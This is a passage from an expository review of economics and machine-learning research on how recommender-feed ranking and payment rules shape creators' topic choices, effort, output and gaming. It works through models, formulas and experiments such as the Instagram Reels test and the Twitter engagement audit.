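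Splitting into several genres also allows creators to make a profit. In a single genre, the worst item in a creator's random mix attracts no users and earns nothing. Creators randomise only among items with equal expected profit, so every item in the mix has an expected profit of zero. With several genres, even a cheap item can attract users whom rivals happen to neglect. For two creators and two users whose tastes have nothing in common, there is an equilibrium in which each creator's profit is 1 − 2/c. At c = 4, each creator wins one user on average and spends half of that income on production. Total income is fixed, so profit per creator still falls toward zero as more creators join.

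Jagadeesan and colleagues leave open whether users gain when creators split between the two tastes, but the answer for this small case can be calculated from their formulas. At c = 4, the average user gets a value of 0.67 when creators split. If a rule forced both creators to stay halfway between the tastes, they would compete harder on quality, and the average would be 0.75. Users do better with the split only when c is above about 20, because below that the loss of competition outweighs the better match. So variety is not a reliable sign of user welfare, at least when very few creators compete.

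The researchers also estimated the splitting threshold from MovieLens ratings. The threshold generally fell as they added dimensions to the embeddings, because users then looked less alike. A platform that describes tastes in finer detail therefore gives creators more reason to specialise, even if the users haven't changed.

### When creators want engagement

A creator who earns from engagement has more reason to specialise than one who earns from views. *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) models creators who divide a total weight of 1 among the features in an embedding. When the feed shows a user an item, the item's creator earns the item's score for that user.

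The table compares two items a creator could make for a feed with two users, a sports fan and a travel enthusiast. The feed shows items with probability proportional to their scores, and rivals' items have a combined score of 1 for each user. An even blend of sport and travel scores 0.5 with both users, while a pure sport item scores 1 with the sports fan and 0 with the travel enthusiast.

| Item | Expected views | Expected engagement |
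|---|---|---|
| Even blend | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Pure sport | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The item that blends features gets more views, but the item focused on one feature gets more engagement, because a higher score brings both more showings and a larger reward from each showing. Acharya and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, each creator puts all their weight on one feature. The result requires varied users who all have at least some interest in every feature. Under the softmax rule, the proof also requires enough competing creators.

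This result is partly due to the limit on total weight. An even blend is worth 0.5 to each group here, but 0.71 in Hron and colleagues' model, where the squares of the entries add up to 1. A "feature" is a number that the feed has learned from ratings, and it may not match a topic that anyone would recognise.

If each user cares about only one feature and the feed shows items in proportion to their scores, creators divide themselves roughly in proportion to the audience. With ten creators and the 60/40 audience, six would make sport content and four would make travel content. A creator who switched from travel to sport would share 60% of users with six others and earn 0.086, down from 0.1.

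Under softmax, whether anyone serves the minority again depends on the temperature. Suppose that all creators make pure sport items and one considers switching to a pure travel item. With two creators, switching benefits that creator if the temperature is below about 0.91. With ten creators, the threshold is about 2.2. Above about 2.5, switching never helps, however many creators there are, so adding competitors doesn't get travel items made here, although it did in the opening example. High temperatures lead all these creators to the most popular feature, whereas the creators in Hron and colleagues' model, who want exposure, converge on a blend.

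Acharya and colleagues computed equilibria for 2 to 100 creators using MovieLens ratings, and found similar results with music and clothing data. At a temperature of 100, all creators targeted the same feature. They began to specialise at around 10 and specialised most at 0.01, the lowest temperature tested. When a simulated audience had little interest in some features, creators targeted those features only at low temperatures.

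Average user welfare fell as the temperature rose. It increased when the feed limited its choice to the 10 or 20 best matches, but fewer runs then reached an equilibrium. Creators' total income rose and fell with user welfare by definition, because the model counts the same engagement as both. The model therefore can't show a conflict between creators and users like the one the padded tap-repair video creates.

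### How much competition can cost users

Yao and colleagues ask how far any such outcome can fall short of what a platform could achieve by assigning topics itself. Each user sees the K items with the highest scores, which lie between 0 and 1, and picks one. The user's enjoyment is the score plus a random amount that the platform couldn't predict, for example because of the user's mood. Creators earn the total enjoyment that users get from their items. Yao and colleagues then prove that

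price of anarchy < 1 + 1/C, where C = (b + 1) ln(b + K) / [(b + K)(ln(b + K) − ln K)] and b = e^(1/s) − 1

Here s measures the size of the random part. C is never below 1, so the ratio is always below 2, and users get more than half of the best possible total.

| Items shown, K | Bound at s = 0.1 | Bound at s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 1.70 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.54 | 1.19 |

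The core of the proof is short. Let W be users' total value in equilibrium and W* the best possible total.

1. No creator would earn more by switching to the item that the best plan assigns to them.
2. After such a switch, the creator would earn at least C times the value that their item adds for users.
3. Summed over all creators, those additions come to at least W* − W, because an item adds more when fewer others already serve the same users.

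Creators' total income equals W, so W is at least C(W* − W), and rearranging gives the bound.

A simple case comes close to the limit of 2. Ten users want sport, nine others each want a different topic, and the feed shows each user one item. If all ten creators make sport, each wins one satisfied user on average. A creator who switched to another topic would also win exactly one, so nobody gains by switching. Only ten of the 19 users get what they want. All 19 would if one creator made sport and the other nine each covered a different topic, so the ratio is 1.9. Yao and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the bound can't be improved much when K is above 1.

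Even if creators don't find a Nash equilibrium, the guarantee covers the long-run average when they learn by trial and error, provided that their average regret shrinks to zero. It assumes that the feed has accurate scores for how well each item matches each user. It also assumes that each user picks one item, and that the random part of that choice follows a particular bell-like distribution.

Randomness improves this bound, whereas it lowered welfare in Acharya and colleagues' experiments. The exposure formulas are almost the same, but the random part represents different things. In Acharya and colleagues' feed, it shows users worse matches, which gives them no benefit. In Yao and colleagues' model, it reflects users picking items they enjoy more than the platform expected. Even five items that match nobody give a user an average value of 0.80 at s = 0.5, just from having a choice. Some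 of the improvement in the table therefore comes from value that every user gets regardless of what creators make, not from better choices by creators.

The bound fails if the platform pays for exposure. For example, a feed might show one item to each of two users. One creator can make either a specialised item worth 1 to the first user and nothing to the second, or a bland item worth 0.05 to each. Everyone else's items are worthless. If the platform pays per view, the creator makes the bland item, because the feed will show it to both users. Total value is then 0.1 when it could have been 1, and the ratio of best possible to actual value grows without limit as the bland item's value approaches zero. If the platform pays for engagement, the creator earns 1 from the specialised item and 0.1 from the bland one, so they make the specialised item and total value is as high as it can be.

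"Engagement" here means the value that users really receive. A platform that paid for watch time would have no such guarantee.

Simulated losses were usually smaller than the worst case. In one test, each creator used EXP3 to choose among 500 MovieLens films, with a tenth of choices made at random, and users saw five items. The ratio was about 1.10 with five creators and 1.02 with 100, compared with a bound of 1.84. In a second test, creators could also make a safe item that everyone liked a little. Rewarding exposure then consistently gave worse results than rewarding engagement, and the ratio sometimes exceeded 2 with more than ten creators. Yao and colleagues had to approximate the best possible total in larger simulations, so the true losses may be somewhat higher.

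### How closely to fit users' tastes

These results all take the platform's estimates of users' tastes as given or assume they are correct. In practice, the platform estimates tastes from a few noisy reactions and has to decide how much weight to give them. It usually does this with regularisation, choosing the user embedding that minimises its squared prediction errors plus λ times the squared length of the embedding. A higher λ makes the estimates less sensitive to noise but biases them toward zero, especially for topics on which the platform has little data.

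*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2025) finds that the best λ is usually lower when creators respond to the feed. Its example has nine items on a popular topic, one on a niche topic, and a user whose true tastes for the two topics are (0.8, 0.6). The average estimate of those tastes is correct when λ = 0 but drops to (0.72, 0.30) when λ = 1. The niche estimate falls more because it is based on a single rating.

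If the ten items are fixed, this bias helps the user, because the feed only has to detect that the user prefers the popular topic. With the noise in the illustration, it gets this wrong about 17% of the time at λ = 0 and almost never at λ = 1, so the user's average value rises from about 0.77 to 0.80. If creators can adapt, however, they make items that match the estimate exactly, so its error carries over to the items and the average value falls from about 0.99 to 0.96.

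For a user who prefers the popular topic, Wang and colleagues prove that competition lowers the best λ when there are enough items and enough noise. For a user who prefers the niche topic, a low λ is best with or without competition, because a high λ can cause the feed to misclassify that user as preferring the popular topic.

A simulation then had ten creators start from real films or videos and repeatedly adjust their items under four reward schemes. The table shows the λ that gave users the highest welfare.

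| Data and number of items shown | Fixed items | Creators who adapt |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 1 item | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| MovieLens, 5 items | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Amazon Instant Video, 1 item | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Amazon Instant Video, 5 items | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

Further tests used up to 50 creators, a music dataset and another method for learning embeddings. The best λ fell in 30 of 32 comparisons and stayed the same in the other two, which both used the same reward scheme and set-up. The best λ fell from 1.0 to 0.2 in one case but only from 0.6 to 0.4 in several others, so a platform couldn't take a suitable value from these simulations. It would also need to know how far its creators follow its estimates, because the result for fixed items applies to any who don't.

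## How dividing attention and pay changes effort and output

A feed's rules affect which topics creators choose, how hard they work and how much they publish. Creators have little reason to make good work if they will get a small audience regardless of quality. If one creator gets the whole audience, the others may stop trying. The platform therefore has to decide how steeply exposure should fall from the best item to the worst, and whether to reward anything besides rank.

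### Winner-takes-all or equal shares

*Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2026) models the feed as a contest. Each of n creators makes one item, and an item of quality q costs q^c to make. All users agree on which items are better. The platform observes every item's quality, ranks the items, and shows the one in place k with probability p_k. It never gives a lower place more exposure than a higher one. A creator earns 1 if the platform shows their item, so p_k is also the expected income from finishing in place k.

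If every place gets the same exposure, no creator makes any effort. Any other rule has no pure equilibrium, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, but Golrezaei and colleagues prove that there is exactly one mixed equilibrium in which all creators use the same strategy.

In this equilibrium with three creators, let x be the chance that an item beats a given rival's item. The item then comes first with probability x², second with probability 2x(1 − x) and last with probability (1 − x)². If last place gets no exposure, every item a creator might make has an expected profit of zero, as in Jagadeesan and colleagues' single-genre case, so its cost equals its expected exposure. If first place gets all the exposure and c = 2, then q² = x², so q = x. Quality is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average item has a quality of 0.50, and the best of the three, which is the one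 users see, has an average quality of 0.75.

The same steps give the results for other ways of dividing exposure:

| Exposure for first, second and third place | Highest quality anyone makes | Average quality of all items | Average quality users see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

Creators make no profit under any of the three rules, so their combined costs always equal the one unit of exposure they share. The rules change only how this spending is divided among the items. When costs are convex (c above 1), the first improvements to an item cost the least, so dividing the spending evenly gives a higher average quality. Users gain more if the spending goes into the items they see.

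Golrezaei and colleagues prove the general versions of these results:

- Giving all exposure to the top item maximises the quality users see, whatever the value of c.
- If c is above 1, sharing exposure equally among all places but the last maximises the average quality of all items. If c is below 1, winner-takes-all does this too. If c equals 1, every rule that gives the last place nothing leads to the same average.
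- If the platform cares about a weighted mix of the two goals, the best rule gives nothing to the last place, equal amounts to all the middle places, and at least as much to first place as to each of those.

Given the third result, the platform has only one number to choose, the share for first place. With three creators, this choice hardly matters. If the platform weights the quality users see at 30% and the average at 70%, the three rules in the table score 0.575, 0.577 and 0.576.

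The choice between winner-takes-all and equal shares affects average quality much more when there are many creators. With 100 creators and c = 2, average quality is 0.02 under winner-takes-all and 0.10 under equal shares, and this ratio grows without limit as more creators join. But equal shares lower the quality users see from 0.67 to 0.10. Nobody in the model benefits from the quality of unseen items, so a platform would accept this loss only for reasons outside the model. Golrezaei and colleagues suggest long-term trust and reputation as possible reasons.

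Even winner-takes-all wastes much of creators' effort, because the losers make items that nobody sees. Hu and colleagues' rule that gives one creator the whole audience and sets a standard that creator must meet achieves 0.95 at the same cost power, with a discount factor of 0.9. With winner-takes-all, however, the platform doesn't need to pick the winner in advance or know what standard creators can meet. Both approaches work only if the platform can judge items it hasn't shown.

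### Exploration and the volume of content

Yao, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms*, study how much creators publish. Each creator has a fixed topic and a fixed level of quality, and chooses only the number of items x to publish in a given period, such as a week. Creator i's payoff is

sum over users j of [x_i × exp(w_ij / τ_j) / (sum of x_k × exp(w_kj / τ_j) over all creators k)] − cost of x_i items

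Here w_ij is how well creator i's work suits user j, and τ_j is the feed's temperature for that user. (The paper uses the inverse of the temperature, so its parameter rises as ranking becomes stricter.) Each user has one unit of attention, and a creator who publishes twice as many items has twice the weight in the competition for it.

If the cost of publishing is convex in the number of items, this game has exactly one pure equilibrium. Creators who follow any of several standard learning rules reach it, even if they observe only their own payoffs. Predictions are therefore more reliable here than in the exposure games of Hron and colleagues, which may have no pure equilibrium.

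A small example shows how the temperature affects output. Two creators compete for one user, who values the first creator's items at 0.9 and the second's at 0.4. Each item costs a tenth of what the user's whole attention is worth. In equilibrium, each creator publishes 10 × P × (1 − P) items, where P is the first creator's share of attention.

| Temperature | First creator's share | User's average value | Items published by both |
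|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 0.71 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.77 | 3.9 |
| 0.2 | 92% | 0.86 | 1.4 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.1 |

At a low temperature, the better-matched creator wins almost all the attention with very few items and gains little by publishing more. The other creator wins almost nothing however much they publish. At a high temperature, relevance matters less, so both creators compete on volume.

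Yao and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tastes, and some creators suit them better than others, stricter ranking always raises the average value users get. Once ranking is strict enough, making it even stricter always reduces total output. They found the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 varied users and 200 creators, using both artificial data and MovieLens ratings.

They then searched for the temperatures that maximised total user value plus half of total output. Starting from almost deterministic ranking, the search raised this measure by over 20%. A separate temperature for each user did slightly better than one for everybody. The best settings used more exploration for users who liked many creators' work about equally, since these users lose little when they see something other than their best match.

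The case for more exploration depends on how much extra output is worth, which the model doesn't determine. If every creator doubled their output, users' average value in the formula would stay the same. Yao and colleagues add output to the objective because users need a steady supply of new material, but they chose its weight of one half, and the 20% gain depends on that choice. The model also assumes that each additional item is new and as good as the last. In practice, a feed that rewards volume also rewards the duplicate uploads that Shin and colleagues' algorithms are designed to prevent, and a high temperature can make creators' topics more alike.

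The paper gives brief evidence from Instagram, whose owner, Meta, employs several of the researchers. They report that when the feed gave certain groups of creators more traffic, more of those creators were active each day and the groups published more. Directing traffic to popular creators often reduced activity among less prominent ones. Across the platform, there was a statistically significant correlation between creators' views and how much they published. The paper gives no figures because a non-disclosure agreement covers the details. The correlation can't show that views cause output, since publishing more also brings more views. The reports about groups that received extra traffic are more relevant, but without details of their size or design, it is hard to tell how strong the effect was. Field experiments on other platforms have tested this effect more directly.

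### Why a platform may show people worse matches

The feeds in Yao and colleagues' model explore at random. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) study who should see each item if a platform aims only to earn money from advertising. They find that the platform should deliberately show some items to people who don't want them, to reward the creators.

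Every creator in the model works in one category and has a given level of ability. An item's quality is ability multiplied by effort. Creators want a large audience, whoever is in it, because it brings sponsorship, sales and recognition. Viewers value quality only in their favourite category. Watching anything, including an advertisement, uses their attention, and they leave if the whole mix isn't worth that attention. Better content therefore allows the platform to show more advertisements.

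Suppose a cookery creator has an ability of 0.3 and one million fans, on a platform with four million viewers. Each viewing takes 0.1 in attention, and fans get value equal to the item's quality. The platform knows the creator's ability and can demand effort up to the value of the exposure it offers. That value is here the square root of the audience in millions. The table compares two audiences, with totals in millions.

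| Audience | Effort | Quality | Total value to fans | Total cost of attention | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million fans | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| 1 million fans and 1.25 million others | 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

The additional viewers get nothing from the recipe, but the creator works harder for their attention, and the fans gain more than the other viewers lose. Chen and colleagues call this an attention subsidy. The viewers who subsidise the cookery creator benefit in turn when the platform uses other people's attention to motivate creators in their own favourite category.

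In this example, the best audience for a creator with an ability of 0.3 is 2.25 million people. The platform shows creators with abilities between 0.1 and 0.2 only to their fans, and those above 0.4 to everyone. Creators below 0.1 get no audience. Chen and colleagues call this jump at 0.1, from no audience to a million people, an attention cliff. It occurs because a tiny audience would motivate so little effort that the item wouldn't be worth even a fan's attention.

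At high temperatures the recommender also shows people poor matches, but creators get the extra exposure largely regardless of what they do. Under this scheme, they lose their whole audience if they don't deliver the agreed quality. Like Hu and colleagues' removal rules, it works only if the platform can observe quality and creators believe it will carry out the threat.

Chen and colleagues' results don't support blaming advertising for these poor matches. If the platform knows everyone's ability and tastes, a planner who cared only about viewers would recommend exactly the same items but remove the advertisements. If abilities and tastes are private, the planner would include more creators than the platform would and, under some further conditions, give each creator at least as much exposure, including to people outside their category. The platform includes fewer creators, and may give them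 less exposure, because it can't turn all of the viewers' gains into advertising revenue. This hurts niche categories most, and they may disappear if their audience is too small.

A platform can also motivate creators with money. When a creator's audience already includes all their fans, the platform weighs a cash payment against the advertising revenue it would lose by giving the creator more exposure. If each additional viewer is worth less to a creator than the last, the platform rewards most creators with exposure alone. It pays only the most able, if anyone, and holds their exposure fixed. When advertising becomes more profitable, rewarding creators with exposure loses the platform more revenue, so it pays more in cash and makes fewer poor matches. Chen and colleagues point out that limits on targeted advertising could therefore make recommendations less accurate.

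Exposure probably matters more to most creators than the platform's own payments. Chen and colleagues cite an EMARKETER projection that sponsored content will provide 59% of US social media creators' revenue in 2026, compared with 24% from platform payouts. But sponsors may pay little for viewers who have no interest in the topic, and the subsidy is less useful if creators place little value on such viewers. The subsidy also works only if viewers must spend attention on an unwanted item before they can recognise and skip it, which is more plausible for a photo or a short post than for a long video.

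### The Shapley mediator

A platform can also tie exposure to what each creator contributes. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz start with four conditions that they think a fair feed should meet:

- It never shows a user an item that has no value to that user.
- If two items are equally good for a user, it shows them with equal probability.
- What it shows one user doesn't depend on which other users are on the platform.
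- It shows a user's best item with a higher probability than any worse item.

They also require stability, meaning that every possible game between creators has a pure equilibrium. They prove that a feed that always shows something cannot meet all these conditions.

The proof uses a game that works like rock, paper, scissors. Two creators can each make any of three items. The entries below show how satisfied three users are.

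| Item | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Paper | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Scissors | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

If one creator makes rock and the other makes paper, a fair feed that always shows something shows user 1 only paper and user 2 only rock. User 3 likes both but prefers rock, so rock gets more than half of that user's showings and wins overall. By the same reasoning, paper beats scissors and scissors beats rock, which is the reverse of the children's game. Whatever the two creators make, at least one can do better by switching to the item that beats the other's, so they never settle.

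Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's solution is a feed that sometimes shows nothing. It sets the probability of showing each item by the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint gain among the people who produced it. If the creators arrive one at a time, each gets credit for the amount by which they raise the user's best available satisfaction. A creator's probability of being shown is their average credit over all possible orders of arrival.

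With two creators, the one with the weaker item gets half of that item's score, and the other gets their own item's score minus this amount. For user 3 in the example, rock gets 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 and paper gets 0.25, so the feed shows nothing 10% of the time. Across all three users, rock and paper now earn 1.15 each, as does any other pair of different items. Two creators who make the same item earn only 0.70 each, so any pair of different items is an equilibrium.

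This "Shapley mediator" has a potential function, a quantity that changes by exactly as much as a creator's payoff whenever that creator switches items. Each profitable switch raises it, and there are only finitely many combinations of items, so creators who keep making profitable switches must eventually stop. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz also prove that the Shapley mediator is the only feed that meets the fairness and stability conditions and shows something with a total probability equal to the best item's score. They show how to compute the probabilities in linear time, although Shapley values are often very hard to compute.

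To achieve this stability, the mediator sometimes shows users the worse item and sometimes shows them nothing. Suppose the only two items have scores of 0.5 and 0.4. The mediator shows the better one 30% of the time, the worse one 20% of the time and nothing the other 50%, so the user's average value is 0.23, compared with 0.5 if the feed always showed the better item. An empty slot does little harm in Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz's main application, an app that places sponsored items next to its own content, but it would make a video feed much less useful.

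Users can still be better off if the mediator leads creators to make better items. In the three-user example from the first section, creator 1 expects 0.70 showings from option A and 1.60 from option B under the Shapley mediator, so it chooses B. Total satisfaction is then about 2.15, even if empty slots are worth nothing. The total is 2.0 when the feed shows everyone their best match and 2.43 under proportional display. Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz conclude from their analysis of user utility that the mediator is no worse than traditional approaches.

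### Paying creators for added value

In *Rethinking Incentives in Recommender Systems* (2023), Yao, Li and colleagues argued against having platforms pay more in total whenever content improves. They objected that such a scheme keeps paying for more of what users already have.

Suppose the platform pays for matched views in the two-creator sport and travel example, but 70% of users now want sport and 30% want travel. Both creators make sport items, because each earns 0.35 that way and would earn only 0.30 by switching to travel. The platform pays them both, although users would lose nothing if one of them left.

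The Shapley mediator doesn't solve this problem. Each sports creator arrives first in half of the possible orders and gets credit for serving every sports fan in those orders, so each still earns 0.35.

Yao, Li and colleagues propose, as an alternative, a family of "backward rewarding mechanisms", in which a creator's pay depends on how far their item outscores those ranked below it. In the simplest case, the best item for a user earns its score minus the runner-up's score, and all other items earn nothing. Two equally good sport items therefore earn nothing, while a creator who switches to travel earns 0.30. In equilibrium, one creator covers each topic, and every user gets what they want.

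Under this rule, improving an item never lowers its creator's pay, but it can lower the platform's total payment. If only one creator makes sport items, the platform pays 0.70 for serving sports fans. If another creator makes an equally good sport item, the platform pays nothing for serving them.

The rule extends to feeds that show several items. Suppose a user's value is 0.7 times the first item's score plus 0.3 times the second's, and the three available items score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The platform pays:

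- 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.16 for the first item
- 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.09 for the second
- nothing for the third

Each payment is exactly what the user would lose if that item disappeared and the lower ones moved up. So if a creator changes their item, their pay rises or falls by the same amount as user welfare. User welfare is then a potential function, and when creators change items one at a time to earn more, each change also makes users better off. They may still stop short of the best outcome if reaching it requires two creators to change at once.

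Like the removal rules, these payments depend on a good measure of what users value. They may also be hard to sustain on a real platform, because two excellent creators with similar work could both earn almost nothing and might leave before either finds another topic.

### Directing creators toward neglected users

Creators on a real platform may not know that a neglected audience exists. *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) therefore models creators who proceed by trial and error. At each step, a creator considers a small change in a random direction and makes it only if it wouldn't lower their payoff.

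One example has five creators and five equally common types of user. The first type has central tastes, and the other four are at equal distances around it. In the only pure equilibrium, each creator serves a different type. But in a simulation, two creators settled on the central users and a third stayed between two of the outer types, without serving either well. A small move toward an outer type would have lost more among central users than it gained. When the platform halved the reward for serving central users, the creators spread out and covered all five types.

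The full method adjusts these rewards automatically. After each period, it multiplies a user group's weight by exp(−α × the group's average satisfaction), where α sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose α is 0.5 and two groups have average satisfaction of 0.8 and 0.2. The ratio of the less satisfied group's weight to the other's rises by 35% in one update, and would be about 20 times its starting value after ten updates if nothing else changed. The method limits the weights so that no group dominates.

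Yao and colleagues tested three ways of using the weights. The platform can pay creators more for serving a high-weight group, raise the temperature for that group, or choose the group's recommendations from a longer list of candidate items. The last two expose more creators to the group, so those creators can notice the demand. In simulations where creators started by chasing the most popular tastes, all three methods eventually raised user welfare above its level without intervention. Longer candidate lists worked best, and with artificial data they improved the average result for every group. Raising the temperature gave less consistent results and widened the differences between groups.

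The researchers then tested longer candidate lists on Instagram Reels for three weeks. They created two separate systems, each with 3% of the platform's creators and 3% of its users. Users saw only items from creators in their own system, and creators reached only users in theirs. One system kept the existing feed and the other used the new method. Creators could therefore respond to only one feed, whereas in an ordinary test that splits only the users, they respond to a mixture of both.

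The change applied only to new items that had not yet been shown a set number of times. Normally, Reels matches each user only with the top 1% of these items by predicted relevance. The experiment divided users into hundreds of groups by characteristics such as country, gender and activity, and updated the groups' weights daily. Groups with weights below 1 still received only the top 1%. Those with weights just above 1 received items from the top 5%, and those with the highest weights received items from the top 90%.

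Likes per showing, the main measure, rose by 1.13% compared with the existing feed. If users had previously liked 50 of every 1,000 items shown, they would now like about 50.6. Showings of new items rose by 0.76%, and showings of items less than two hours old rose by 3.7%. The average user watched items on 0.71% more topics. All these differences were statistically significant.

The next table divides the user groups by size into four bands, each with about a quarter of all traffic.

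| User groups, from largest to smallest | Change in likes per showing | Change in showings of new items |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | +0.43% | +2.64% |
| 6–20 | +1.40% | +0.62% |
| 21–74 | +0.75% | +1.42% |
| 75 and above | +1.36% | +0.11% |

The largest groups gained least in likes per showing, which fits the aim of helping neglected users, but the gains didn't rise steadily as groups got smaller. The experiment's measure of neglect also differed from the theory's. The weights depended on how each group's likes per showing had changed from the previous two days, so a group that had always been poorly served wouldn't gain weight unless its results got worse.

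Effects on creators were smaller. The number of creators active each day rose by 0.17% among those with more than 1,000 followers and by 0.06% among the rest. The weekly changes for the more popular group were −0.2%, +0.24% and +0.48%. Yao and colleagues see this as a promising trend and suggest that three weeks may have been too short for most creators to respond. They don't say whether any of the creator results were statistically significant, and three weekly figures are too few to establish a trend.

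The researchers interpret the gains for users as a sign that many creators began making more targeted items for niche groups. However, they don't report whether creators changed their topics, worked harder or published more items. The new feed also changed which existing items people saw, which could have raised likes and topic variety even if creators changed nothing. Topics that were shown more also had more new items, but the correlation was only 0.2 and doesn't show which caused the other. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the new feed increased likes over three weeks, but little evidence that it did so by changing what creators made.

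## What creators make when the feed optimises for engagement

The Instagram experiment measured success by likes. Most of the models so far assume that the feed can measure what an item is worth to users. Real feeds mainly measure engagement, so they can also reward creators for changes that make items worse, such as padding the tap-repair video.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's feed with what its users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 US users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the engagement-based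 feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Users' ratings | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

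Twitter's internal tests found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based feed. When asked, users slightly preferred that feed's tweets in general, but they did not prefer its political tweets.

In a study first posted in 2023, Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted from the roughly twenty collected. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. A feed that follows stated preferences might therefore show people more of what they already believe, although twenty tweets is a very small pool.

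The study's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Both sets of tweets were also written by people who may already have adapted to the feed, so comparing them can't show how the feed changes what people post.

### Why quality and gaming rise together

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model that adaptation. Whereas creators in the strategic click-bandit choose only a preview, each creator here chooses both the item's quality, q, and its amount of gaming, g, which covers tricks such as sensational wording or padding. In the paper's main example:

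- engagement = q + g
- the user's value = q − g/t + α
- the creator's cost = q + γg

Here t is the user's tolerance for gaming, α is the value of an item made with no effort, and γ is the cost of gaming relative to quality. Since γ lies between 0 and 1, raising engagement through gaming always costs less than raising it through quality. The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement, excluding items whose value to that user is below zero, which the user would refuse. A creator's payoff is the chance that their item is shown minus the cost of making it.

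Suppose t = 1, α = 1 and γ = 0.1. A creator who invests nothing in quality can raise gaming to 1 before users refuse the item, which gives engagement of 1 at a cost of 0.1. To reach engagement of 1.5, the creator must also add quality, or users will refuse the item. The lowest-cost combination is quality of 0.25 and gaming of 1.25, at a cost of 0.375. Reaching the same engagement through quality alone would cost 1.5.

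Creators therefore add only as much quality as it takes for users to tolerate more gaming. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users have the same tolerance and gaming isn't free, items with more gaming have at least as much quality as those with less in every equilibrium. If tolerance varies, this pattern holds among items aimed at the same group of users but not necessarily across all items.

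They tested the prediction on survey data from the Twitter audit. They measured gaming by readers' ratings, from 0 to 4, of how angry the tweet's author was, and quality by the tweet's number of likes. The table shows the rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if angrier tweets always had more likes and 0 if there were no relationship.

| Tweets | Engagement-based feed | Chronological feed |
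|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Non-political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

All the correlations except the last are statistically significant but weak. Immorlica and colleagues suggest they may be weak because people use the anger scale differently.

A bigger problem is that likes are themselves a form of engagement. If anger makes tweets popular, angry tweets will have more likes even if they are no better. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) reports that posts about political opponents are substantially more likely to be shared. The correlation is consistent with the model, but it may only confirm the model's starting assumption that gaming raises engagement. A real test would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on users' reactions, such as ratings by fact-checkers.

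### User welfare under three ranking rules

Immorlica and colleagues compare engagement ranking with two alternatives. One ranks items by quality alone, which a real platform could do only roughly because it can't observe quality directly. The other picks at random from the items the user would accept. The table applies their formulas to two creators and identical users, with t = 1 and α = 1. A welfare of zero means users are no better off than if they hadn't used the platform.

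| Ranking rule | Quality of the item shown | User welfare | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, gaming is free | 0.67 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Engagement, gaming costs half as much as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 | 1.19 |
| Quality | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under random recommendation, creators make no effort of any kind, and users get the baseline value of 1. When gaming is free, creators under engagement ranking make items as good as they would under quality ranking, but they add so much gaming that users gain nothing. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random recommendation whenever all users have the same tolerance and a no-effort item has some value to them. If a no-effort item has no value, welfare is zero under both rules.

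Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas. Creators would then need less effort to work out how to game them, and quality rises as gaming takes less effort. In this example, reducing that effort to zero raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 (first two rows). But it also lowers user welfare from 0.08 to zero, because gaming increases even more than quality does. The argument for transparency therefore works only if the goal is quality in this narrow sense.

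Large differences in users' tolerance for gaming cause another kind of loss. A creator who games enough to win the most tolerant users drives the others away, so each creator has to pick a group. With N groups whose tolerances are far enough apart, a creator can expect to win only about 1/N of users, and so invests less in quality. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with free gaming in which the average quality users see is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 under quality ranking. With enough groups, even engagement can be lower than under quality ranking, so a platform that cared only about engagement would do better to rank by quality. This can't happen when users are all alike.

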